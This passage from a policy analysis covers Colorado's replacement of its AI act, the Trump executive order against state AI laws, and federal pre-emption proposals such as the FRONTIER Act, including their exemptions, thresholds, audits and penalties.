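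The case for adjustable limits is that AI changes faster than legislation, so a fixed threshold may exempt increasingly dangerous models. Ziosi and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma": acting too early risks entrenching rules that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. An adjustable threshold eases the dilemma because legislators can act early and correct the figure later.

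For compute thresholds, the case for adjustable limits is stronger than the case for fixed ones, because compute is only a rough proxy for danger. The objection that adjustable limits create uncertainty is mostly about timing, and a legislature can meet it by requiring notice of changes and exempting training runs already under way. It can also set a range that the agency must stay within. The EU's version also answers the objection that adjustable limits are undemocratic, because elected politicians can block a change.

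### Colorado's small-business exemption

Colorado's experience suggests that exempting small firms does not quiet opposition for long. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, was closer to the EU's high-risk rules than to SB 53. It covered AI systems used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and required developers and deployers (businesses that use them) to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

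Deployers with fewer than 50 employees did not have to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact or publish a statement about their use of AI. They had to use the system as its developer intended and could not train it on their own data. They still had to take reasonable care and tell people when AI was involved in a decision. Start-ups that built AI tools did not get this exemption, however small they were.

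Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on a revision in 2025. *Colorado Legislature Passes Major Rewrite of Landmark AI Act, Shifting Compliance Focus* reports that they used a special session only to delay the law. The new effective date was 30 June 2026. According to the law firm Proskauer, the legislature then replaced the law "before it ever took effect", so no small business used the exemption.

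A working group of interested parties proposed a replacement for Colorado's AI law on 17 March 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that even the group's members thought the proposal needed more work. The bill, SB 26-189, appeared on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that it passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Governor Polis signed it on 14 May, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

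The new act has no exemption for small companies, as the National Law Review and the compliance vendor GLACIS both note. But it drops the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments for everyone, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Those were the main duties the old exemption lifted, so the legislature in effect extended most of the exemption to every company.

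The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives an employer with 30 staff the same duties as one with 30,000 when it uses software that ranks job applicants. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the software, which it can do with a prominent public notice, and keep records for three years. If it rejects someone, it must explain the software's role within 30 days and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

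The legislature kept many exemptions, but based them on activity or on other regulation instead of size. The act does not cover spell-checkers, narrow procedural tasks or fraud prevention. Most health-care businesses are exempt except when they make employment decisions, and insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as complying. A general chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or configures it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid them, so its maker can meet the second condition by writing the terms that way.

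Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) calls the new law "far from a deregulatory measure" because its disclosure duties reach more kinds of business. It still passed almost unanimously, which suggests that lighter duties for everyone did more to reduce opposition than the small-business exemption had. It also helped that the old law was weeks from taking effect and that xAI had sued in April to stop it. The exemption may still have won votes in 2024, even though it did not prevent the law's repeal.

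Colorado also gave its Attorney General a power like the one California had removed. The act applies only when software "materially influences" a decision, and the Attorney General may make rules on what that means, including presumptions. If a rule presumed that every ranking shown to a recruiter materially influences the decision, the act would cover most hiring tools. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that a hearing on proposed rules was set for 26 October and that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit.

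### How federal law could undo the bargains

Congress can override state laws, which is called pre-emption, and this could upset any bargain made over a state law. A company might accept a narrow state law in exchange for exemptions, then persuade Congress to override it. Legislators who gave up audits to get a governor's signature would then have neither the audits nor the law. SB 53 also uses pre-emption on a smaller scale, because another of the September concessions stopped California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

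President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California was the hardest hit because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

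An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one also asked the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would. The draft was to leave in place state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and a state's own purchase and use of AI. SB 53 fits none of these exceptions. They apply only to the proposed federal law, so they do not stop the Justice Department from suing. The order did not deter the states much. By June 2026 they were increasingly passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month.

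### The bills in Congress

The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would have created a new exemption in California. The state's AB 2013 requires AI developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) said the draft would override that law and require transparency reports only from frontier developers, "exempting open source-developers, startups, and lower resourced organizations".

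In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as a sponsor Scott Peters, one of the eight members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. The bill would override state rules only on catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general laws, such as the public nuisance law California is using against OpenAI.

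The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says this narrowing answered the main objection of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, which "now backs the bill". The account comes from a sponsor, but the trade is well documented because it includes the objection, the change and the group's new position.

The FRONTIER Act would also reverse several concessions in SB 53, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from July. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights would count as critical safety incidents even if no one was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach. A developer that broke the audit or reporting duties could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53 has no daily multiplier. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend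 a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and defying such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

The bill's size test would also cover some developers that have lighter duties under SB 53. The bill defines a large developer as one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A start-up that earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion in that time would have the heavier duties under the bill but would be in California's lower tier.

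But the Commerce Department official in charge could only raise the thresholds, so any later change without a new law would exempt more developers. States could not impose their own catastrophic-risk rules on the exempted developers. The summary is also unclear about whether existing state laws would survive. It says states may not impose "new substantive obligations", which might spare laws already in force, but it names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets.

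Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would bring back, at federal level, duties close to those Newsom vetoed in 2024.

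The White House, by contrast, was moving towards less regulation. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes how executives of leading AI companies met Trump in late September and endorsed a plan that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think a federal standard is possible but expect the patchwork of state laws to continue. A Democratic bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, before the new Congress can vote.
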